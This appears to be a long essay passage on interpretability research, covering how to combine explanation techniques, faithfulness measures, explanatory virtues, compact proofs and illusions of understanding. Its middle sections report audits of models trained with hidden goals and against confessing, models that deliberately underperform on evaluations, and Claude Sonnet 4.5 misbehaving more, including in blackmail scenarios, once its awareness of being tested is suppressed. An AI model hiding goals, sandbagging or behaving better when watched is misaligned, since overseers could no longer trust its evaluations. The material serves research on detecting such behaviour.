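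It is doubtful that two of the four are separate kinds of explanation. One is meant to be understandable to the person who receives it, but we want that of every explanation. The other, role explanation, gives reasons for using a model, which is a justification. The classification also has no separate category for explanations of how training produced a behaviour. Yao accepts that it is neither complete nor the only possible one. Its most useful idea is that each kind of explanation needs its own test of success, so a clear presentation cannot make up for a false diagnosis.

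### When a second finding adds evidence

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the bank's network uses foreign birth. The regulator has a technique that gives a positive result for 80% of networks that use it and 20% of networks that do not. A positive result is therefore four times likelier if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule shows how to combine this result, $E_1$, with a positive result from a second technique, $E_2$:

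$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\lnot H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid\lnot H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid\lnot H,E_1)} .$$

The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 4. The first result multiplies them by 4, which gives even odds, or 50%. The effect of the second result depends on how likely the second technique is to be wrong when the first is already wrong:

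| Second technique | Chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false and the first result was a false alarm | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has independent errors | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Shares some of the first technique's errors | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Always repeats the first result | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An independent technique can also lower the probability. If its result is negative, the regulator is back at 20%.

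Techniques for studying networks can share errors. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can each give income the same score in two models where raising income has opposite effects, so their agreement is not evidence of what raising income would do. Barez and colleagues warn that when one language model writes the descriptions of every feature, its systematic errors can spread to all the descriptions.

A model's own account may not be independent either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small language models to predict how their own behaviour and each other's would respond to changes in a prompt. The two models predicted each model's behaviour equally well. If this holds more widely, a model may explain itself using only evidence that an outside reader also has, and agreement between its explanation and the reader's would add little. Other researchers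 have found signs that models have private information about themselves, so the question is open.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets out conditions under which agreement between techniques should count as evidence. It starts from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". The techniques must have the same goal, which rules out comparing an account of a single refusal with an account of the whole model. Each technique must also be reliable by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Heatmaps that look the same for a trained network and a random one fail this condition. Finally, two techniques should not agree where they ought to differ. If their explanations match even for unrelated cases, their agreement on the case of interest is probably spurious.

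For a case $z$, Schuster and Boge define agreement as

$$d\big(X(z),\,\phi(\hat X(z))\big)<\varepsilon .$$

$X(z)$ and $\hat X(z)$ are the two explanations, $\phi$ translates one into the form of the other, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The researcher chooses the translation and the tolerance, $\varepsilon$. This is a weakness because a large enough tolerance would make any two explanations agree, much as an unrestricted translation can match any algorithm to a network. Schuster and Boge also accept that consistent explanations can be wrong, and that researchers still need to measure how often explanations that pass their tests are correct.

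### Searching for hidden behaviours

Researchers can test techniques on a model that they have deliberately given a hidden property. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal of exploiting the systems that graded it during training. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to find it, using different techniques and with different access to the model. Three teams succeeded, all of which had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

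This is only weak evidence for the pluralist argument. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of access, skill and luck, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the parameters, so their success may not have come from looking inside the model. In another exercise that year, behavioural tests were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on evaluations.

An AI investigator can repeat such exercises many times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess to it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

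| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus responses from the target after a change to its activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. In models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker kind of training against confessing, five such tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger kind of training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But several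 other tools did better than the autoencoder, including one that used only prompts.

The results for Petri show how extra evidence can do harm. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Unhelpful evidence takes up some of an investigator's limited time.

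Each run in *AuditBench* gave the investigator only one tool in addition to chat, so the paper does not show what would happen if an investigator combined many. A more capable investigator might also use the tools better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that adding a technique always improves an investigation.

Planted behaviours may also make some tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when shown a line of code that returns a random number from 2 to 11, Gemma 3 27B often gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the code's two settings apparently caused this mistake, which occurred in 26 of 30 responses when they were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

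The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read such conversations and predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Sometimes Opus could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three had helped to find planted behaviours, but none improved Opus's predictions. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool, which describes activations in words, stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Because all three read activations, they may miss the same links, in which case agreement between them would be weak evidence. The researchers excluded interventions because changing the prompt would have given Opus the answer, so the test doesn't show how much combining a conversation with experiments would help.

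### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of one technique exposing another's error. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the researchers had noticed features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" growing stronger during training. These features were active when Sonnet read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing them made Sonnet mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on short scenarios of this kind and on longer automated audits.

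We would expect a score of 0% from a well-behaved model, but also from a badly behaved one that recognises tests. Running more tests of the same kind would have repeated the error. The features suggested where the error might lie, but researchers had to measure Sonnet's behaviour again to find out how often it would misbehave without those features. The result therefore depended on combining the techniques.

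It is less certain how much the result shows. The rise in misconduct could be a side effect of the suppression, which one can check by subtracting random patterns of the same size and seeing whether misconduct rises as much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness of tests was not the main reason for the model's better scores, because it also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from ordinary use. This is compatible with the 8%, since a model can improve and still look better in tests than it is. Anthropic later found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Evidence that a model recognises a test is therefore a reason to check its score, but does not by itself show that the score is wrong.

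### Whether causality unifies explanation

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, blames the field's many conflicting techniques on its failure to look for the true causal model of the system being explained. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. Karimi distinguishes questions about data, about how a network works, and about why it made a particular decision. A causal model contains the information needed to answer them, namely which things occur together, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if something had been different.

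Karimi supports the view with two theorems. Under standard assumptions, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all these questions accurately and completely, and any other model gets at least one wrong. Both results follow almost directly from the paper's setup, which defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one question. Karimi replies that the theorems describe an ideal to approximate, much as statisticians compare real classifiers with the best possible one. That is a reasonable use for them, but it does not show that every explanation has to be causal.

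The bank's complete file of parameters and operations is a true causal model of the trained network's computation. We can use it to work out the effect of any change to the network, but nobody can learn from reading it why the bank refused the loan. Karimi grants pluralists most of what they want. The paper accepts that people cannot follow billions of small variables, and recommends grouping them into larger ones that suit the person asking. It also accepts that no single division into variables is correct for everyone, and that questions about bias in the data concern a causal model of the world, not of the network.

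The remaining dispute is about explanations that do not cite causes. Arithmetic explains why the order of the goods does not affect the total at any working cash register, but it is hard to see what cause it identifies. Karimi also discusses the objection that such equations have difficulty expressing how people reason with intuitive ideas about objects and forces, and how they ask what a reasonable person would have done. The causal view is more convincing as a standard for the large group of claims that something made a difference to an outcome. If someone says that an address or a neuron made a difference to the refusal, we should ask what would have happened without it, whichever technique the claim came from.

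### Whether one complete account would be enough

Some researchers hope to replace partial techniques with a complete account of a network's internal algorithms. Barez and colleagues call this ambitious interpretability and describe the case that Leo Gao made for it in 2025. If we understand only part of a model, we cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the rest. This is a serious objection to combining partial techniques, because ten techniques that all miss the same rare trigger are no safer than one. Gao proposes to begin with loose standards and tighten them as methods improve. One standard is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and another is whether a feature's description predicts when the feature will be active.

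The obvious difficulty is the amount of work a complete explanation would take. Gao accepts that current tools are nowhere near giving a complete account of a large model, and ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Even a complete account of the mechanism would leave out the history of training and what people use the outputs for, so we would still need other explanations, and premises 1 and 2 would still hold. It would mainly weaken premise 3, since nobody would need a second technique to corroborate an account already proved correct.

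### The simplest method that works

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer nearly all of a network. Barez and colleagues call its new approach pragmatic interpretability. The team advises researchers to choose a task on which success would show real progress, then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more elaborate methods only when these fail. In the shutdown experiments, the team only needed to read Gemini's reasoning and clarify its instructions, and stopped once the model complied every time.

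The team welcomes a range of methods in the field, whether or not they involve looking inside the model. But its advice counts against using many of them in one investigation, because each takes time and may add nothing. Karvonen and colleagues provide some support for this. They looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a tool that describes activations in words to form a hypothesis about why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model ignored a faulty calculator and gave the right answer to a problem because it had already worked out the answer itself. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Such guesses still have to be tested, but producing them may not require an elaborate tool.

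It can be hard to tell whether a simple method has worked. Sonnet's 0% looked like success. Gemini's perfect compliance solved the practical problem, but several motives could explain it. The team's advice is therefore more useful for fixing a behaviour than for explaining it. A second technique seems most worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences and the first technique has a known weakness that the second does not share.

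### Many methods and one microprocessor

More worryingly, many techniques together could still miss what matters. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand at every level. They had a complete map of its transistors and connections, which an earlier project had made from microscope images. They also had a record of every transistor's state and every wire's voltage as the processor ran, which is far more than anyone has for a brain.

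The methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. For example, when the researchers disabled transistors one at a time, they found that some were essential for only one of three video games. But each transistor does a small general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is devoted to a game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

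Adding more methods of this kind would probably not have helped, because they lacked concepts such as "adder" and "register". The regulator's calculation has the same limitation, because Bayes' rule can only shift probability among hypotheses that the regulator has already thought of.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect. Researchers can change a network's activations in more informative ways than destroying one part at a time, and they have used such changes to explain small circuits. But nobody designed the trained network from parts with definite jobs, as people did with the chip, so there may be no tidy plan to recover.

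### What pluralists have to rule out

Two techniques sometimes disagree because they answer different questions. For example, removing one of the applicant's two problems gives a different score from adding one problem to a perfect application. But a pluralist who explains every disagreement this way will never have to admit that a technique failed. If the regulator's second technique gives a negative result, the regulator should lower the probability that the network uses foreign birth from 50% to 20%. Dismissing the result as an answer to a different question would wrongly leave the probability at 50%.

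The remedy is to write down the question, and the results that would count against the hypothesis, before using the techniques. The tolerance in Schuster and Boge's definition also needs to be set in advance, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the explanations can make them agree or disagree at will.

Selective reporting would do similar damage. Suppose the regulator tries six independent techniques, each with the error rates given above, and announces only that at least one gave a positive result. This would happen for almost every network that uses foreign birth, but also for

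$$1-0.8^6\approx 74\%$$

of those that do not. The announcement should therefore raise the probability only from 20% to about 25%. People who hear about the positive result need to know how many negative ones there were.

Explanations that answer different questions still have to be consistent with one another. If behavioural tests show that changing the address changes the score, an account of the network in which the address has no effect is wrong or incomplete, even if it answers an engineer's question rather than the applicant's.

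Each technique also needs to be tested on cases where researchers already know the answer. Barez and colleagues recommend testing automated explanations on features that people have already explained, and publishing the estimated error rates with any new findings. The 80% and 20% in the regulator's calculation should come from tests of this kind, on networks similar to the bank's. Success on planted behaviours is not enough, since all three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had helped with those.

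## What makes one explanation better than another

Two techniques can both do well on cases with known answers and still give different explanations of the bank's network. Choosing between these explanations requires standards for judging them directly. Some standards depend on the reader, but others, such as whether an explanation is true of the network, are the same for everyone.

### Faithfulness

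Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does internally. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) stresses that faithfulness comes in degrees and that the right way to measure it depends on the situation. For example, we may need a perfectly faithful account of how a chatbot handles questions about poisons, while a rough one will do for recipes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can match a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Suppose a network evaluates $5-((2-3)+7)$ by keeping a running total. An explanation in which the network works out each bracket first is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because only the final answer matches.

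Formally, the value $s_i$ that the explanation gives for each stage $i$ should closely match the model's activations $x_i$. But $s_i$ may be a single number, such as a running total, while $x_i$ is a list of activations, so comparing them requires a translation. An unrestricted translation can match any algorithm to a network, so the definition means little unless it specifies which translations are allowed.

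Researchers mostly test faithfulness by intervention. They change something, rerun the model and compare the result with what the explanation implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for an attribution. It must predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states. Suppose an attribution implies that hiding the applicant's income would lower the risk score by 0.30, and the score actually falls by 0.28. If the tolerance is 0.05, the attribution meets the first condition. But if the bank never trained the network on forms with a blank income, the drop may only reflect how the network reacts to an unfamiliar kind of form. The second condition seems more useful as a warning than as a rule, because applied strictly it would exclude most experiments on circuits, where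 developers seldom train models on the altered activations that the experiments create.

For circuits, researchers often add two further tests, completeness and minimality. Back-up parts show why they are needed. Suppose neuron A adds 0.3 to the risk score for unsteady income, and neuron B adds the same amount only when A is inactive. Let $F$ be the total that a set of neurons adds. A circuit $C$ that contains only A matches the whole model $M$, since both add 0.3. Completeness requires them to match even after we remove any part $K$ of the circuit from both:

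$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\approx 0\quad\text{for every }K\subseteq C .$$

If we remove A, the circuit adds nothing but the model still adds 0.3 through B, so the circuit is incomplete. Minimality requires every part $v$ of the circuit to make a difference under some condition:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large for some }K .$$

Once we have added B to the circuit, removing B alone changes nothing, but removing it after A reduces the total from 0.3 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. These tests can conflict. A circuit with 30 parts also has over a billion subsets, so in practice researchers can check only some of them.

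An intervention also tests only the inputs that somebody tries. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about one input to every input within a set distance of it. For instance, it can certify that the same few words receive the most attention across all those inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs, but relies on verification software that cannot yet handle leading models.

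### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good, since the bank's complete file of parameters and operations is perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a fuller set of standards. They start with four conditions that a valid mechanistic explanation must meet:

- It is about the model, not the larger system. A chatbot also includes a method for picking words from the network's probabilities, and perhaps tools such as a search engine.
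- It is "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model.
- It is causal and mechanistic, leading step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

These conditions define one kind of explanation. An account of a network's purpose does not meet them but may still answer somebody's question. The causal condition is also open to dispute. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, which are not causal at all. This is plausible for the function that a network computes, since $2+3$ does not cause 5. But when a computer runs the network, changing a stored activation changes what happens later, and mechanistic explanations are about that process.

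The bank's file meets all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and accept that it is valid but not good. They describe what it lacks in terms of what philosophers call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

### Fitting the data together

Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the observations $x_T$ that researchers used to construct it. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later observations, $x_I$:

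$$\mathrm{Acc}(E)=P(x_T\mid E),\qquad \mathrm{Fruit}(E)=P(x_I\mid E).$$

Sutter and colleagues' match between an algorithm and untrained language models was accurate but not fruitful, because it failed for new names.

An explanation can also connect observations that would otherwise look like coincidences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this co-explanation and measure it by comparing the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

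$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log_2\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)} .$$

Suppose a network has two yes-or-no outputs, and each is "yes" half the time. If they were unrelated, both would be "yes" with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. If one neuron controls both, they always agree, so the probability is $\tfrac12$. The shared-neuron explanation makes this observation twice as probable, an advantage of $\log_2(\tfrac12/\tfrac14)=1$ bit. If the outputs agree in 20 independent trials, the advantage is 20 bits, or a factor of about a million. The shared-neuron explanation is also riskier, because a single disagreement between the outputs would refute it.

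Unification is the same gain averaged over the observations we should expect, so we can calculate it before seeing any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that work on circuits does poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one task at a time even when several tasks share parts. But connecting many facts is not enough to make an explanation good. They cite an analysis by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, which finds that conspiracy theories often connect facts unusually well but have to be very complex to do so.

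### Simplicity and being hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity:

- Parsimony counts the things that an explanation refers to.
- Conciseness, $|E|_B$, is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation, given background knowledge $B$.
- Complexity, $k(E)$, is typically the length of the shortest program that can generate the explanation.

Lower is better for all three measures, but they can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a single feature from a dictionary of $2^{20}$, about a million, while another uses three features from a dictionary of $2^6=64$. The first description is more parsimonious. But identifying its one feature takes 20 bits, while identifying the other three takes only $3\times6=18$, so the second description is more concise, if we ignore the features' strengths and the cost of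 describing the dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size. Complexity can differ from both parsimony and conciseness, since a table of the first million square numbers is very long but a very short program can generate it.

A further virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves once a year while her daughter visits Hades. We could replace the characters with others and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because each detail affects what the theory predicts, including that Australia has winter while Greece has summer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit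 would increase

$$hv(E)=\log_2\mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E).$$

Suppose we explain a chatbot's refusals by saying that it refuses whenever a request combines two dangerous chemicals. But it answers a few such requests, so we add the exception "unless the message begins with a greeting". If this exception improves the fit by 5 bits, it makes the observations $2^5=32$ times more probable. But if it also adds 20 bits of complexity, the score changes by $5-20=-15$ bits, and we should leave the exception out.

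The formula captures Deutsch's idea only partly. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither term, so the score doesn't penalize the myth for allowing the swap. It does penalize the myth for including gods at all, because we could delete them, still predict one winter a year, and save bits. The score also depends on the language we use to measure complexity. If we had a notation that expressed the patch in 4 bits, the score would rise by 1.

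### Whether simplicity points to truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the explanatory virtues, including simplicity, are signs of truth. They admit that parsimony is hard to measure, because it is often unclear what counts as one thing, and that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. Van Fraassen, however, holds that a theory's simplicity is a reason to use it but not to believe it.

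Trained networks are some reason for this doubt. "Claude added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens" is shorter than the account with two parallel paths and also gives 95, but it seems to be false. Training reduces errors on the data but need not produce the mechanism that is easiest to describe.

The schoolbook account becomes much less accurate once we count Claude's activations among the observations, so simplicity should not have decided the matter. Simplicity still has a smaller role. If two explanations differ only because one makes an extra claim, the one without it is at least as likely to be true, since the probability of $A$ and $B$ together cannot exceed the probability of $A$. This is a good reason to leave out untested details, but it does not help us choose between two different ways of computing XOR, because neither is just the other with claims added.

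### Measuring understanding by proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. They use the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, then measure how high that minimum is and how much computation the proof takes. In episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Gross describes this as measuring how far an explanation compresses a model. Wu and colleagues later used the method in the dispute about shuffles.

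Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. Someone who knows nothing about how such a network works can still prove how accurate it is by trying all $64^4\approx16.8$ million inputs. Understanding the network makes most of these checks unnecessary. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy what they attend to. Because attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, a mixture of two wrong answers can do no more harm than the worse one alone. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

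| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking even these | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one step based on the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last proof leaves out a step based on the finding that some parts of the calculation hardly vary between inputs. Adding this step doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of computation.

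These proofs must hold even if the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out take their worst possible values, whereas an ordinary test might replace those parts with zeros. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. The method therefore appears to reward faithfulness as well as simplicity.

Worst-case guarantees get weaker as networks grow. If each of ten stages could enlarge an error by 10%, a guarantee would have to allow for a final error $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ times the original, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. When they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suggest that estimates of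 typical behaviour might eventually replace worst-case guarantees.

Researchers have also had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores deriving the proofs from a crosscoder instead. A proof needs an exact definition of success, which is much harder to give for "does not mislead the user" than for "reports the largest number".

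Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs, a method Jaburi helped develop, above clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They accept that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights, so for now the method is more useful for grading explanations than for finding them.

### Explanations made of parts

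A compact proof gives a grade to a whole explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also set a standard for its parts. The explanation of each component must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, within a tolerance that the user chooses. "This part is a mathematical function" is true but fails the test. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the shortest total description,

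$$L=L^{\text{rep}}+L^{\text{int}} .$$

$L^{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their connections, and $L^{\text{int}}$ is the number needed to relate the components to ideas that people understand. Suppose we split a large component into smaller ones, which reduces $L^{\text{rep}}$ by 40 bits but increases $L^{\text{int}}$ by 60. The explanation is then 20 bits worse overall, so a mathematically simpler description can be harder to understand.

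This is a helpful way to state the trade-off, but $L^{\text{int}}$ depends on the person and is hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues suggest measuring $L^{\text{rep}}$ in a way that favours structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse ones. If those expectations are wrong for a particular network, compressing its description may not make it clearer. The tolerance is also a problem because small errors in every component can add up to a large error in the whole, as they did in the compact proofs.

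### When a simplification becomes a falsehood

Short explanations of large networks leave things out, and many also contain statements that are not strictly true. To explain the refused application, LIME makes many altered copies of it, records the network's score for each, and fits a linear formula to these scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The bank could then tell the applicant which entries matter most in the formula. But the network does not use this formula, and its scores sometimes differ from the formula's. Babic and colleagues therefore call such explanations rationalisations that create a false impression of understanding.

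Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the charge as an argument:

1. The simple model computes a different function from the network.
2. It does not always match the network's outputs.
3. An explanation with both faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts 1 and 2 but rejects 3, because good scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, treats molecules as if they did not interact. A more accurate equation allows for their interactions, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Similarly, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

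Such deliberate inaccuracies are called idealisations. Fleisher thinks that idealisations, including LIME's, help in three ways: they make a model simple enough to grasp, they show which factors make no important difference, and they set aside some real causes so that we can concentrate on others. For example, LIME showed that a classifier was wrongly relying on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, even though LIME's linear formula was not how the classifier worked.

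This is a good reply to the claim that a false model can never explain anything, but the comparison with physics is weaker in practice. A physicist knows that a zero for the forces between molecules means "too small to matter here", while an applicant who sees a zero next to "address" will probably take it literally. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law stops working, but LIME's users may not know how far its formula holds. Fleisher acknowledges that current methods often disagree, and claims only that there is no objection to them in principle. The defence also covers only accounts of what triggered an output, not of the network's internal steps.

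Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the question. Suppose the applicant's risk falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as income rises by two units, and then stays at 0.6. A linear formula that subtracts 0.1 per unit correctly predicts the effect of one more unit, but for five more units it predicts a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Suppose also that changing the address would alter the score by only 0.005. Leaving the address out is harmless if the applicant wants to know the main reason for the refusal, but it gives a false answer to a regulator who asks whether the address has any effect. Once we fix the question, the range of inputs and the size of error that matters, we can check the simplification by rerunning the network, and the result will be the same whoever asks.

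When Claude explains how it adds, it describes the schoolbook method, including a carrying step that it does not seem to take. The description is therefore not a simplified version of the two parallel paths.

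## Feeling that one understands and understanding

Most people who read Claude's account of carrying the 1 would probably feel that they understood how it adds, even though the account seems to be false. This is a problem for anyone who tests explanations in the easiest way, by asking people whether they are satisfied. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on a well-known series of psychological experiments to argue that feeling that one understands something is often disconnected from understanding it.

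### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

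One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a bank employee who knows that 0.794 means high risk may feel that they know how the network works.

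A drop in someone's rating of their own understanding does not show what they failed to understand. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. Trying to explain a zipper may therefore make people more modest about their understanding in general, without revealing a gap in what they know about can openers. Finding that gap requires testing what they can explain or predict about can openers.

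Receiving an explanation may make the illusion worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, as in an online video. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know anything they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. It predicts that the illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get.

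Researchers may also be prone to the illusion of understanding, such as when they judge heatmaps by eye. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal models and preregistration (recording hypotheses before collecting data). Both make it harder to feel that an explanation fits regardless of the results.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If feeling that one has been given a reason were enough, an empty explanation should work as well as a real one. The classic evidence for this comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked 120 people about to use a university library's photocopier if the experimenter could go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

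| Reason given | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. The experiment therefore suggests that people pay less attention to reasons when little is at stake, not that they will accept any sentence with "because" in it.

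The evidence is also thin for such a famous study. The groups asked for a small favour had only 15 or 16 people each, so 60% agreement means 9 people and 93% means 14. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) notes that the original paper has 1,514 citations, some of them quite uncritical. In one study from a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the kind of reason affected how many people agreed, which suggests that they were listening to it.

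Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. They asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who would rather not eat salad. The app was a mock-up that always recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

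Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results, compared with six of those given real explanations and two of those given none. Trust was also higher with either kind of explanation than with none. Four people in each of the groups given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without one did.

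These groups are too small to establish much. The explanations were also not quite empty, because they included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That promise may have persuaded the four people who chose the salad, who said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Other studies found the opposite effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever accuracy they had observed. Empty or bogus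 explanations can therefore raise or lower trust regardless of how good the system's advice is.

### Four measures

Researchers who test explanations on people mostly use four kinds of measure:

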